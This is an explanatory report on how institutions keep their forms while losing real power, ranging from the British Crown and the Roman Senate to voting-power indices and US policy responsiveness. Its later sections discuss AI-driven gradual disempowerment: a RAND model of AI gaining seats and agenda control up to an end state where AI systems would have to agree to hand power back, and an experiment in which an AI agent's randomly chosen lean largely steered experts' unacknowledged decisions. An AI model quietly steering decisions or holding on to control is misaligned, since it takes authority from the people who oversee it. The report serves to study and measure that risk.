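# Early warning signs that institutions keep their forms while losing their power

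## What does it mean for an institution to keep its form but lose its power?

An institution can keep its offices, ceremonies and legal powers after others have started making the decisions it used to make. The Roman Senate went on meeting for centuries under the emperors. British monarchs still approve every act of Parliament, and none has refused one since 1708. In this report, formal authority is the power that a law, a constitution or a title gives to an office or body. Effective authority is the power to change what happens by deciding differently. Hollowing is the loss of effective authority by an institution that keeps its formal authority.

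For example, the founder of a family firm, now eighty, keeps the title of chair and signs the budget every January. Ten years ago the founder sent two budgets back, and the firm changed its spending as a result. Today the founder's children settle the budget with the bank in November, and the suppliers have their contracts by Christmas. If the founder refused to sign, the deliveries would come anyway. Someone who read only the firm's minutes would find the same title, meeting and signature in both decades.

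The question has come up again because AI systems now prepare many of the decisions that officials and managers formally make, and may later do much of the work that states and companies have needed people to do. Some researchers warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state while every office and election stays in place.

### Bagehot and the British Crown

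The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot gave the best-known description of hollowing in 1867, though he did not use the word. In *The Cabinet*, the first chapter of his book on the English constitution, he complained that people described their government in phrases that had been true in their fathers' time. He wrote that the constitution had continued in "connected outward sameness, but hidden inner change". One error he attacked was the textbook theory that monarch, Lords and Commons shared sovereignty, so that nothing could happen without the assent of all three. The theory described formal authority correctly, and a bill still needs the monarch's assent today, but Bagehot thought it was badly out of date as an account of who made the decisions.

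Bagehot divided old constitutions into "dignified" parts, which excite and preserve the reverence of the population, and "efficient" parts, which do the actual work of ruling. Queen Victoria headed the first and the Prime Minister headed the second. Bagehot thought the dignified parts were useful because a government has to win obedience before it can use it. In his words, they "raise the army, though they do not win the battle". He gave two explanations for their hold on people. The first was that most of the population was too uneducated to care about the business of government and so responded to theatre, a contemptuous view that is hard to accept today. The second was habit, since people find it easiest to obey what they already obey. If that is right, anyone who takes over the real decisions has a good reason to keep the old offices in place.

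On his account, the real decisions had gone to the Cabinet, a committee of leading politicians whom Parliament in effect chose to run the government. Two details matter for detecting such a shift. First, the Cabinet could dissolve the House of Commons that had created it, although that power legally belonged to the Queen. The Crown's legal power was therefore still in use, but by other people. Second, the Cabinet ordinarily kept no official minutes, so it left hardly any record of its work, even though the ceremonies were well documented.

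The Crown lost its powers one at a time over more than two centuries, and the veto went early. UK Parliament's chronology *1689-1714* dates the last refusal of royal assent to 1708, when Queen Anne turned down a bill to set up a militia in Scotland. (Hazell and Morris's *If the Queen Has No Reserve Powers Left* (2017) gives the year as 1707, because the English year then began in late March.) Anne acted on the advice of her ministers. A French fleet was on its way to Scotland to support a rival claimant to the throne, and the ministers feared that the militia would side with him. According to an article in The Globalist, Parliament itself had changed its mind and wanted the bill refused. If so, even the last veto is poor evidence that the monarch could block a bill independently.

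The Crown kept its power to choose ministers for much longer. Bagehot wrote that a century before his time the Crown still picked the ministers, though no longer the policy. William IV dismissed a prime minister, Lord Melbourne, in 1834, and no monarch has done so since. In 1931 George V persuaded Ramsay MacDonald to stay on at the head of a new coalition. Hazell and Morris recount that as late as 1963 the monarch still had some discretion when a Conservative prime minister left office mid-term, because the party did not elect its leader and the Palace consulted party grandees instead. The Conservatives began to elect their leaders in 1965, and this change in party rules ended the monarch's discretion without any statute.

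The monarch's power to dissolve Parliament shows how completely formal authority can be separated from effective authority. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 abolished this power, and Parliament restored it in 2022. The Institute for Government's *The monarch, royal family and parliament* lists it among the monarch's powers but adds that in practice the monarch uses it only when the government asks. Losing and regaining the formal power did not change the monarch's influence over election dates, which was negligible throughout.

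The power the monarch lost went mostly to the House of Commons and the ministers who depended on it. Most British adults had no vote in 1867, so the Commons was not broadly representative, but it answered to more people than a hereditary monarch did. Later reforms let more people vote in elections for the house that already held the power. Hazell and Morris describe the result as a democratic republic in all but its monarchical forms. Hollowing is therefore a neutral term, and whether a case of it is good or bad depends on where the power went.

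The loss of power also comes in degrees. Bagehot (2001), in a modern edition of *The English Constitution*, claimed that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her. According to an essay from the Deutsches Historisches Museum, Victoria had more influence than he allowed, though she could not resist a united cabinet. A divided cabinet would presumably have left her more room. Hazell and Morris say the modern monarch likewise keeps a last reserve power for extreme cases, such as a prime minister who seems to have lost the support of the Commons and refuses to let it meet. They find it hard to imagine anyone in Britain needing that power.

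### Four things that resemble hollowing

Open abolition is the easiest case to distinguish from an institution keeping its form but losing its power. In 1999 Parliament voted for a law that removed the right of most hereditary peers to sit in the House of Lords. The peers who left lost their formal and effective authority on the same day. Because this kind of change is made publicly, people don't need early warning signs to detect it.

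An institution that was empty from the start is harder, because on any given day it can look exactly like a hollowed one. The most careful treatment comes from three political scientists who study Latin America. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019), in *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, measure the strength of an institution by the difference it makes:

S = io − po

Here io is the outcome with the institution in place, and po is the best estimate of the outcome without it. S is the absolute distance between the two, and a strong institution has an S well above zero. S doesn't measure the share of its goal that an institution achieves, because that would rank a rule that fully achieves a minimal goal above one that achieves most of an ambitious goal.

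S can shrink to nothing because people ignore the rule, or because politicians rewrite it whenever it gets in their way. The version closest to hollowing is what they call insignificance, where everyone complies with a stable rule but would behave the same without it. Their main example is Peru's Constitutional Tribunal, which dates from President Alberto Fujimori's 1993 constitution. On paper it was a serious check on the government, but the legislature named all seven judges and passed a law requiring six votes to strike anything down. Any two judges could therefore save a law the legislative majority cared about.

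A second example is laws that require governments to consult indigenous communities before mining or drilling on their land. Brinks and colleagues cite a count by the researcher Torres Wong of 66 such consultations in Bolivia, Mexico and Peru, all of which ended in approval. The count alone does not prove that the consultations lacked power, because communities might have approved after winning payments or changes to the project. Another scholar, Falleti, argues that consultation in Bolivia brought real benefits once the government had adopted rules to implement it. Stronger evidence is that laws in Mexico, Peru and elsewhere gave communities no means of stopping a project. In Colombia, however, some communities secured a veto over particular projects with the backing of the Constitutional Court.

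These cases differ from hollowing in their history. Fujimori's tribunal, for example, never had real power to lose. Showing that an institution has hollowed out requires evidence that its decisions made a difference at an earlier date and no longer did at a later one, while its formal powers were much the same at both.

Even comparing S at two dates can mislead, because S also falls when an institution succeeds. Brinks and colleagues give the example of seatbelt laws. In some places drivers are so used to buckling up that the law could probably disappear, at least for a while, without much effect. Similarly, a court that no longer strikes down laws could have succeeded, if legislators have come to accept its principles, or it could have lost its power. The difference shows only when somebody powerful wants something the court would forbid.

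Some empty institutions also begin to use their powers. In *How Regime Self-Preservation Could Accidentally Democratize Russia*, the political scientist Schulmann (2017) uses the term "dormant institutions" for bodies that exist in law but not in practice, because decisions are made elsewhere. Her main case is the Russian parliament, which neither appoints ministers nor manages the budget. Dormant institutions keep their legal powers, and she argues that they tend to become active when personal rule weakens. The Fascist Grand Council, which Mussolini had created, turned against him in 1943, and the king then used his own neglected power to dismiss him. Empty institutions can therefore still matter a great deal, but it is much harder to predict when they will. Schulmann thought in 2017 that Russia's formal institutions were gaining strength relative to its informal ones, but three years later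 the parliament approved the constitutional change that let Vladimir Putin run for president again.

Reversible delegation is the third thing to rule out. Every large institution lets others act for it, and a parliament that allows ministers to write detailed regulations has not necessarily lost any power. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) offer a useful test for autocracies in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*. They hold that a ruler shares power only if the deal gives a rival some of the spoils, such as money or posts, and also shifts power so that the ruler would lose something by breaking the deal. Saudi Arabia meets only the first condition. Citizens get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no means of holding the ruler to the bargain. Meng and colleagues call this a pure spoils transfer.

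They contrast it with a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite faces occasional threats of revolution from the poor. The elite can promise to redistribute wealth, but it has no reason to keep the promise once the threat passes. If it extends the vote instead, the poor can win elections and set policy even when there is no threat of revolution. To take back that power, the elite would have to stage a coup, which is costly and may fail. But where institutions are weak, a ruler's promise to share power through them gives a rival little protection. The rival needs its own force to defend the deal, and it could use that force to overthrow the ruler.

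Meng and colleagues ask when a ruler has really given power away. The same reasoning applies to an institution that believes it has only lent its power. As long as it can easily take the power back, it still has effective authority, however rarely it steps in. As doing so becomes harder or riskier, the delegation turns into a transfer, perhaps without any change in the law. In Bagehot's example of the Cabinet, the Commons can always vote a government out, but the government may respond by calling an election, and the members who voted against it then have to defend their own seats. This test is difficult to apply because nobody knows how hard or risky it is to take a power back until someone tries.

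Institutions often lose political fights, and a defeat doesn't show that the loser had no power. Brinks and colleagues mention that courts in Chile sometimes struck down ambitious proposals from the reformist governments that followed Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. Those governments could still legislate within the constitution and try again. A defeat becomes a step towards hollowing when it takes away the means of winning later, for instance if a parliament loses a budget dispute and with it the right to see the accounts.

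### Leading and lagging indicators

Effective authority depends on what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way, which nobody can observe directly. Formal measures of power get closer by calculating how often a voter or bloc could swing a result. An indicator is something countable that stands in for what one cannot see, such as the number of bills a monarch refuses in a decade. Economists distinguish leading indicators, such as orders for new machinery, which tend to fall before a recession, from lagging ones, such as unemployment, which usually peaks after it. A leading indicator of hollowing moves before the loss of effective authority is complete or widely recognised, while a lagging indicator only confirms a loss that has already happened.

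The last royal veto, Anne's in 1708, is a slow, lagging indicator of the Crown's loss of power. Two years without a refusal meant nothing in 1710, and it took decades of unbroken assent before anyone could be confident that hers had been the last. By itself, it was also a poor guide to the Crown's other powers, since William IV dismissed a prime minister 126 years later. Other signs appeared well before 1708. The UK Parliament chronology records that a 1690 act set up a Commons commission to oversee how the Crown used its revenue, and that a 1694 act provided for elections every three years. This makes control of money and of the electoral calendar plausible things to watch, but the evidence supports no stronger claim, because with one country and a known ending it is easy to find an earlier event that looks like a warning.

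Another problem with a low count of refusals is that it can have several causes. In the family firm, the founder may sign every budget out of real agreement. The children may instead draft each budget to avoid a refusal, in which case the founder has a good deal of power and never needs to use it. Or the signature may no longer matter. Earlier drafts of the budget would help to distinguish these cases if they showed the children cutting items they expected the founder to reject. So would the accounts for a year when the founder was ill and nobody signed.

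## How can we tell who really decides?

If the founder of a family firm falls ill and the deliveries still arrive, the founder's signature has probably stopped mattering. The illness is informative because it removes the signature but leaves the children, the bank and the suppliers as they were. Such accidents are rare, so researchers usually have to estimate what would have happened if a person or body had chosen differently. Sometimes they can calculate this from the voting rules, but more often they have to infer it from a long record of decisions, which is much harder.

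### Counting the votes that matter

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf published a way of measuring power under a voting rule. A council member has one swing for each way the other members could split for and against a proposal that would leave that member's vote to settle the result. The member's Banzhaf index is their swings as a share of all members' swings.

The standard example is the council of the European Economic Community, where the governments of the six founding states voted from 1958. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could therefore change the result only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes between them. But each of the other states had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never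 change the result.

Luxembourg can therefore be left out, which makes the remaining swings easy to count by hand. West Germany has a swing whenever the other supporters have 8 to 11 votes. That happens in five cases: France and Italy alone, France and Italy with either Belgium or the Netherlands, and Belgium and the Netherlands together with either France or Italy. Belgium has a swing only when the other supporters have 10 votes, which takes the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large states, so it has three swings.

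| State | Votes | Share of votes | Swings | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 24% | 5 | 5/21 (24%) |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 12% | 3 | 3/21 (14%) |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 6% | 0 | 0 |

Luxembourg had a seat, a minister and 6% of the votes, but under this rule it had no effective power from the start. When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg's share fell to 2 votes out of 58, or about 3%. The new threshold was 41. The four largest states now had ten votes each, which left them one short, and Luxembourg could make up the difference. Its power had risen from nothing, but an indicator based on vote shares would have shown a decline.

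The index describes a voting rule and leaves out the politics around it. The Community's founding treaty also required unanimity for many decisions, which gave Luxembourg a veto. For some others it required four states in favour as well as 12 votes, so the three large states needed a fourth, which could be Luxembourg. The index also gives every split equal weight. If France and West Germany always voted together, half of the splits would never occur, and the real chances of a swing would be quite different. The index can therefore prove that a member is powerless under a given rule, because a vote that matters in no possible split can't matter in the likely ones, but it can't prove that a member with many swings has much influence.

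### The power to write the proposal

Banzhaf's calculation also takes the proposal as given. Agenda control, the power to choose which options reach those who formally decide, can matter more than the votes. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed this in 1978 with a simple model of a budget referendum.

Suppose a school board wants a budget of 100 and needs a majority of voters to approve it. The median voter wants 40, with as many voters wanting more as wanting less. If voters reject the board's proposal, the budget is 0. Assume the median voter judges a budget only by how far it is from 40. Budgets of 0 and 80 are equally far from 40, so the board can win by proposing 80 or slightly less. The budget is then about twice what the median voter wanted, even though everyone voted freely and the count was honest.

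In general, if the median voter wants m and the fallback is a lower figure q, the board can get up to 2m − q, or its own wish if that is smaller. The fallback therefore matters a great deal:

| Budget if voters reject the proposal | Budget the board obtains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 |

In the last row, the fallback is already higher than the median voter wants. The voters would refuse any increase and the board would never propose a cut, so the budget stays at 60. In the rows above, the board does better as the fallback gets worse for the voters. A routine clause about what happens after a rejection can therefore shift more power than a change in who votes.

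The voters in this example still have some effective authority. With no referendum the board would spend 100, so the vote moves the budget by 20. If anyone could propose amendments, a majority would bring the budget down to 40, a change of 60. The difference of 40 is the influence voters lose because only the board can write a proposal.

The model assumes that the board knows what voters want and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Voters who can reject an offer in March and expect a better one in April have much more bargaining power. To judge how much power a vote gives people, an observer should therefore check whether they can amend the proposal, what happens if they reject it, and whether there is time for a second one. Turnout and the margin of victory reveal very little about these conditions.

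### RAND's model of losing influence to AI

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use both coalitions and agenda control to study how people could lose influence to AI. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research institute. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. It is built from decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Under its 12-vote rule, the council of 1958 had four minimal coalitions, none of which included Luxembourg. One was the three large states together, and the other three each combined two large states with Belgium and the Netherlands.

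Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. For example, if a committee of five officials awards grants by majority vote, any three of them can settle an award, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions of three people each.

According to the model, AI could reduce the officials' influence in three ways. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the agency automates much of the work and cuts the committee to three officials, any two of them can settle an award, so the size of the minimal coalitions falls from three to two. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems become members of the deciding group. If they take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members, but only one is entirely human. Only the composition metric changes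 as a result. In the third, AI agenda control, all five officials keep their seats, but an AI system draws up the shortlist of applicants.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux want to use it as a fixed point for measuring how far people are from an irreversible loss. They recommend that researchers design tests of how AI systems affect who decides, because existing tests cover capabilities, safety and alignment but not this. They also want governments to consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure, and organisations to check regularly whether they could still take decisions back. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes plans for "agency audits" of new models.

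The composition metric matters most because the other two are ambiguous on their own. A committee that can act only when all five members agree has the same single minimal coalition for every change it might make, which is the whole committee. A country with an absolute monarch also has a single minimal coalition, as would a world in which one AI system settled everything, though hardly anyone would confuse the three. Coalition size can also mislead. When the committee moves from unanimity to majority voting, its minimal coalitions shrink from five members to three, but no member has lost a seat and proposals that most of them support can now pass.

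The choice of what to count also affects the result. West Germany and Belgium each belonged to three of the council's four minimal coalitions. Counting only memberships would make them look equally powerful, although West Germany had five swings to Belgium's three. Anyone who publishes a trend in coalition data needs to fix the method in advance, because otherwise the choice of method could produce the trend.

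Agenda control is even harder to detect. If an analyst looks only at the grants committee's final vote, the AI-written shortlist changes none of the three metrics, since any three officials can still pick any applicant on the list. To see the loss, the analyst must also count the applicants left off the list, whom no group of officials could choose. But Boudreaux himself says in the RAND interview that people wouldn't know about the options an AI system had excluded. Analysts therefore need a record of what the system discarded, and organisations would have to start keeping one before they suspected a problem.

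Requiring a minimum level of human participation could also protect less than it seems to. Suppose every decisive coalition must include at least one person. The committee with three officials and two AI systems satisfies this rule, because the two systems can't reach three votes by themselves. Yet the two systems and one official can outvote the other two officials every time. The rule also counts an official who always follows the AI system's advice as a full human member.

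Some influence never passes through a formal decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from implicit ones, which exist because states and economies need people to take part. A government that needs soldiers and taxpayers has to keep them reasonably content even if none of them sits on a committee. A coalition count would miss the loss of this influence unless the loss affected who sits on the deciding bodies.

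The data are within reach, at least for formal bodies. An analyst would need to know who took part in each kind of decision, what rule combined their views and which options were open to them. Parliaments and company boards publish some of this, but a ministry that settles a question by email does not, and a market has no voting rule to analyse. The number of possible coalitions doubles with each extra member and passes 134 million at 27 members, but a computer can handle that many or work from a sample. The more serious problem is that measuring a trend requires figures from before the AI system arrived, and most organisations have no reason to collect them yet.

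Boudreaux's claim that the end state is irreversible rests on practical reasons, not on the mathematics of coalitions: AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from thousands of procedures would be costly. Each reason could hold to a greater or lesser degree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* uses two separate quantities: how much influence people have at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the estimated probability, under stated conditions, that they will keep meaningful influence or regain it. A country under foreign occupation might score low on the first and fairly high on the second. People who still make most decisions but could no longer manage without their AI systems might be in the opposite position.

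### A veto that nobody uses

A body that has not rejected a proposal in twenty years may be powerless, or it may be so powerful that nobody sends it anything it would refuse.

The school budget shows why a voting record can't tell us whether the voters' decision binds the board. If it does, the board asks for 80 and the voters approve it every year. If the board could ignore the result, it would ask for 100, and the voters might well approve that too, out of habit or because they saw no point in refusing. Either way, the minutes show twenty approvals and no rejections. A board that knows exactly what voters will accept never loses a referendum, however much power the voters have.

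Vetoes mostly happen when a proposer misjudges what the other side will accept, or wants a public fight. A falling number of vetoes can therefore mean that a body is losing power, or that the people who draft proposals have learned what it will accept. A rising number might only reflect inexperienced drafters. Boudreaux suggests tracking the override rate over time, meaning the share of an AI system's recommendations that the responsible person changes or rejects, but this measure has the same problem.

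A more useful test is whether proposals change when the approving body's preferences change. If the median voter comes to want 30 instead of 40, the board's best offer drops from 80 to 60. The voters still approve it without a veto, but the budget has changed with their preferences. If the vote is a ritual, the board keeps asking for 100.

### Whose preferences predict American policy?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page applied this idea to a whole country, examining whether US policy follows the preferences of average citizens, the well-off or organised interest groups. Gilens had collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether people favoured a particular policy change. For 1,779 of these questions, he and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those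 at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also recorded which side the interest groups took and whether the change happened within four years.

Bashir (2015) reprints the central result. A larger coefficient means that policy followed that group's preferences more closely:

| | Each group on its own | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
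| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that average citizens seem to have a good deal of influence when analyzed alone, but little or no independent influence once the other two groups are included. They concluded that average citizens got what they wanted mainly when the well-off wanted it too. Newspapers announced that America was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not used that word for their finding.

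It is hard to separate the influence of the two income groups because they want much the same things. The correlation between their preferences is 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly in step, and it is still 0.78 after a correction for shared survey error.

Bashir tried to show that the method could not detect the influence of average citizens, but his simulation gives little reason to reject the original estimate. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had a substantial coefficient of about 0.4, and the method put it at essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. However, he had converted the artificial outcomes into a simple yes or no, which reduced the true coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30. He then applied a filter, meant to make the artificial data resemble the real data, that discarded about 95% of the datasets and kept those in which average citizens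 happened to look weak. Without these two steps, the estimate is near zero in less than 1% of trials.

Bashir's simpler counts do not depend on the simulation. The two income groups took opposite sides on only 185 questions, and average citizens got their way on 47% of them. Changes that at least 80% of average citizens wanted happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes that at least 80% of the well-off wanted. Even when neither group favoured a change, it went through 23% of the time. The full statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it left out most of what determines American policy.

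These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that elites nearly always win, but they are weaker evidence that average citizens have influence. If policymakers ignored both groups, each would still win some of the disagreements by chance. Average citizens also preferred the status quo more often than the well-off did when the two disagreed, and most proposed changes in American politics fail, so average citizens could have won many of the 185 cases simply because nothing changed. Such wins would not show effective authority, which is the ability to bring about the outcome one wants.

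In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns raised a second objection, based on the agreement between the groups. Suppose 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the rich want more school funding, while 52% of middle-income people and 40% of the rich want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on both issues, but both put school funding first. A politician who listened only to the rich would still start with the policy the middle liked best. Enns found that this pattern was common. Even on the roughly 18% of issues where the groups were more than ten points apart, their levels of support had a correlation of 0.68. On this account, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed the middle and ignored the rich.

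Gilens pointed to policies that one group strongly favoured, where the affluent were twice as likely to succeed. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison used 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Twenty national policies could matter a great deal, depending on which they were. The title of Gilens's reply, *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, sums up the disagreement. More importantly for the question of who decides, people who get what they want only because someone else wants it too have no protection if that other person changes their mind.

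The dispute is still going. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that Gilens's habit of analysing only the issues with a clear gap between income groups created a statistical illusion called Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern inside each part of the data vanishes or reverses when the parts are combined. An invented example shows how it works:

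| Kind of proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich like it more | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The rich like it more | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The rich like it less | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The rich like it less | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Within each kind of proposal, 20 points more support goes with 10 points more adoption, for both the poor and the rich. But when all four rows are combined, adoption rises from 20% to 50% as support among the rich goes from 30% to 70%, and falls from 40% to 30% as support among the poor rises over the same range. An analyst who saw only the combined figures would conclude that policy follows the rich and ignores the poor.

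The example is awkward for Enns too, because something made the proposals that the rich preferred more likely to pass, and the influence of the rich is an obvious candidate. Enns does not claim to have shown that the groups have equal influence. The 2026 paper uses simulations to show that a lack of visible difference doesn't prove equal responsiveness, and it concludes that Gilens's data can't settle the question. It also finds that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for organised interests. Enns lists several studies that found similar responsiveness to different income groups, including one by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien from 2017.

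On balance, the claim that average Americans have no influence is much less secure than its fame suggests, and the claim that they have as much as the well-off is unproven. The data also don't show how much influence the very rich have. The 90th percentile in 2022 meant a family income of about $155,000, which Enns notes is what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. And the surveys cover only proposals prominent enough for a pollster to ask about, so the 1,779 questions leave out any idea that somebody powerful kept from getting that far.

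### Changing the advice at random

People who work with AI systems will often agree with them, just as middle-income Americans often agree with richer ones, so records of agreement will be equally hard to interpret. But AI systems have the advantage that researchers can change what a system recommends and see whether the decision changes.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in working out causes from data. Each specialist analysed a dataset with the help of an AI coding agent, then recommended rolling out or discontinuing a policy. The analysis included four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ. For each of these, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists did not know that it had been chosen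 by chance.

On the four analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the agent. Because a coin flip picked the agent's option, shared opinions can't explain the difference, whereas nobody could rule out that explanation in the American data. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which might have been chance. But the coin flips taken together predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. This last analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence.

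All the options were defensible, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, and the specialists might have resisted advice they thought was wrong. Even so, a coalition count would have recorded a single human decision-maker in every case. Asking the specialists would not have helped much either. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and although 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

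## How did emperors, kings and senates lose power while keeping their offices?

Historians can often find out who controlled what a ruler needs in order to be obeyed: revenue, armed force, appointments and access. Controlling access means deciding who may speak to the ruler and which business reaches him, so it is a kind of agenda control. People at the time could see much of this too, because somebody had to pay the soldiers and somebody's name had to go on a court judgment. But historians can't rerun the Roman Empire with different advisers to test who made the decisions, in the way that researchers can test the influence of an AI agent.

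### The Roman Senate and assemblies

Under the Roman Republic, citizens' assemblies elected the magistrates and passed the laws, and two consuls headed the government for a year at a time. The Senate, a council of several hundred current and former magistrates, directed finance and foreign policy. Decades of civil war ended in 30 BC, leaving Julius Caesar's adopted son Octavian as the only remaining commander. In January 27 BC he told the Senate that he was giving up his powers. The senators begged him to stay, and he kept command of most of the army and received the name Augustus.

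Augustus left a list of his achievements, the *Res Gestae*, for public display after his death. In chapter 34 he claims to have transferred the state from his own power to the Senate and people. After that, he writes, he surpassed everyone in *auctoritas*, or personal influence, but had no more *potestas*, or legal power, than his colleagues in each office. *Augustus, Res Gestae*, a page on the ancient history site Livius, calls the text propaganda. The claim about his colleagues is true in a narrow sense, since a consul who served beside Augustus had the same consular powers. But Augustus also held the powers of several other offices, a combination no colleague had.

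Cassius Dio, a senator of the early third century, gives a much less flattering account in *Dio's Rome, Volume 4*, an old translation of his Roman history. Augustus divided the provinces, leaving the peaceful ones to the Senate and keeping those that had enemies on their borders or might revolt. He said the senators should enjoy the best of the empire while he took on the danger. Dio thought the real purpose was to leave the senators without soldiers. Governors of the Senate's provinces were chosen by lot, served for a year and wore no sword. Augustus picked the governors of his own provinces, who wore swords and stayed as long as he liked.

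Augustus took his provinces for only ten years and joked that he might hand them back sooner. According to Dio, the Senate then renewed the grant twice for five years and three times for ten. The Senate could legally have refused each renewal, but that would have meant refusing the man who commanded most of the legions. Later emperors received their powers for life, but they still held a festival every ten years as if they were renewing them.

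The Senate also lost control of revenue. Augustus sent his own financial agents to every province, including the Senate's. The public treasury stayed legally separate from his own money, but Dio says Augustus spent both as he pleased, and admits that he himself could not tell which had paid for repairs to the roads around Rome. Augustus also kept Egypt under a governor who ranked below a senator, and Egypt's wealth reduced his need to bargain with anyone over taxes, as oil income does for some modern states.

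Under Augustus, the Senate knew little about Rome's armed forces and public revenues, so it was not directing the army's budget. When Augustus fell ill in 23 BC and expected to die, he gave his fellow consul, Piso, a book that listed the forces and revenues, and gave his ring to his general, Agrippa. Piso was legally his equal but apparently still needed Augustus to give him the figures. Augustus recovered, and when he died 36 years later, his successor Tiberius had a similar document read out to the senators. In *The Annals*, Tacitus (2017, modern translation) writes that Augustus had listed the troops, fleets, provinces, taxes and payments in his own hand.

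Elections lasted longer. Augustus nominated some candidates himself and let the people vote on others. In AD 14 Tiberius moved the election of praetors, the magistrates just below the consuls, from the people to the Senate. He nominated twelve candidates and personally recommended up to four of them, whom nobody could reject. Tacitus reports that the people only grumbled, while the senators were glad to stop paying for votes. The assemblies went on meeting. Dio, in *Roman History, 58.20*, writes that the candidates still went before the people to produce "the semblance of a valid election", and that this was still the custom in his own day, two centuries later. Caligula gave the people their elections back, but there were rarely more candidates than posts and the experiment soon ended. The last known law passed by an assembly dates from about AD 97.

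Access to decisions and information also narrowed, though less visibly. Augustus took the most important bills to a small council, made up of the consuls, one holder of each other magistracy and fifteen senators chosen by lot, who served for six months. The full Senate still tried cases and received ambassadors. After Tiberius left Rome for good in AD 26, soldiers under Sejanus, the commander of his guard, handled much of his correspondence. Dio complains that before Augustus all public business came to the Senate and people, so everyone heard of it and many wrote it down. Afterwards, he says, much of it happened in secret, and people distrusted even what the government published because they could not check it.

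Consuls are the easiest thing to count. Two held office at a time, so appointing more in a year meant shorter terms.

| Year | Consuls | Average term |
|---|---|---|
| A normal year of the Republic | 2 | 12 months |
| A typical year under Nero (AD 54–68) | 4 | 6 months |
| AD 69, a year of civil war | at least 16 | 6 weeks or less |
| About AD 190, under Commodus | 25 | about 4 weeks |

The figure for Nero's reign follows from Suetonius's remark in *The Life of Nero, 15.2* that Nero usually appointed consuls for six months. In the year with 25 consuls, Cleander, a former slave who ran Commodus's household, was selling the posts. An office that changes hands every four weeks can't have had much to do with running an empire, so the count is a convincing sign of weakness.

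The number of consuls each year would have failed badly as an early warning. Short consulships had already become common in the 30s BC, while Octavian and his rivals were dividing control of the state. Full-year terms returned after 27 BC, and Dio notes that Augustus and most of his colleagues served whole years until 23 BC, when Augustus resigned so that more men could hold the office. Someone counting consuls in 25 BC would have concluded that the Republic was recovering, although Augustus already controlled the armies and the money. The later rise in the number of consuls also met an ordinary administrative need for former consuls to fill the empire's senior posts.

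In Rome, control of the army was the first power to shift, and it shifted openly. According to Dio (*Roman History* 43.45), the Senate voted in 45 BC that Julius Caesar alone should have soldiers and administer public money. That arrangement ended with Caesar's murder the next year, but in 43 BC Octavian marched on Rome and made himself consul at nineteen. Dio writes that he thanked the senators for what he had just forced them to grant (*Roman History* 46.47.1). Control of revenue and governors' posts shifted in the 20s BC, and control of elections in AD 14. Lawmaking by the assemblies faded over the rest of the century.

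Of the two main sources, Tacitus wrote about a century after these events and Dio more than two centuries after. Both were senators, so they had reason to mourn the Senate. But Dio thought that monarchy was an improvement and that Rome could not have survived as a democracy, so regret doesn't explain his account. He also includes evidence that the Senate kept some power. In *Roman History, 55.34*, Augustus speaks among the last in Senate debates so that others can make up their own minds, and his vote as a judge counts the same as anyone else's. This made a difference only if senators would have dared to vote against him, and we can't tell that from the procedure alone.

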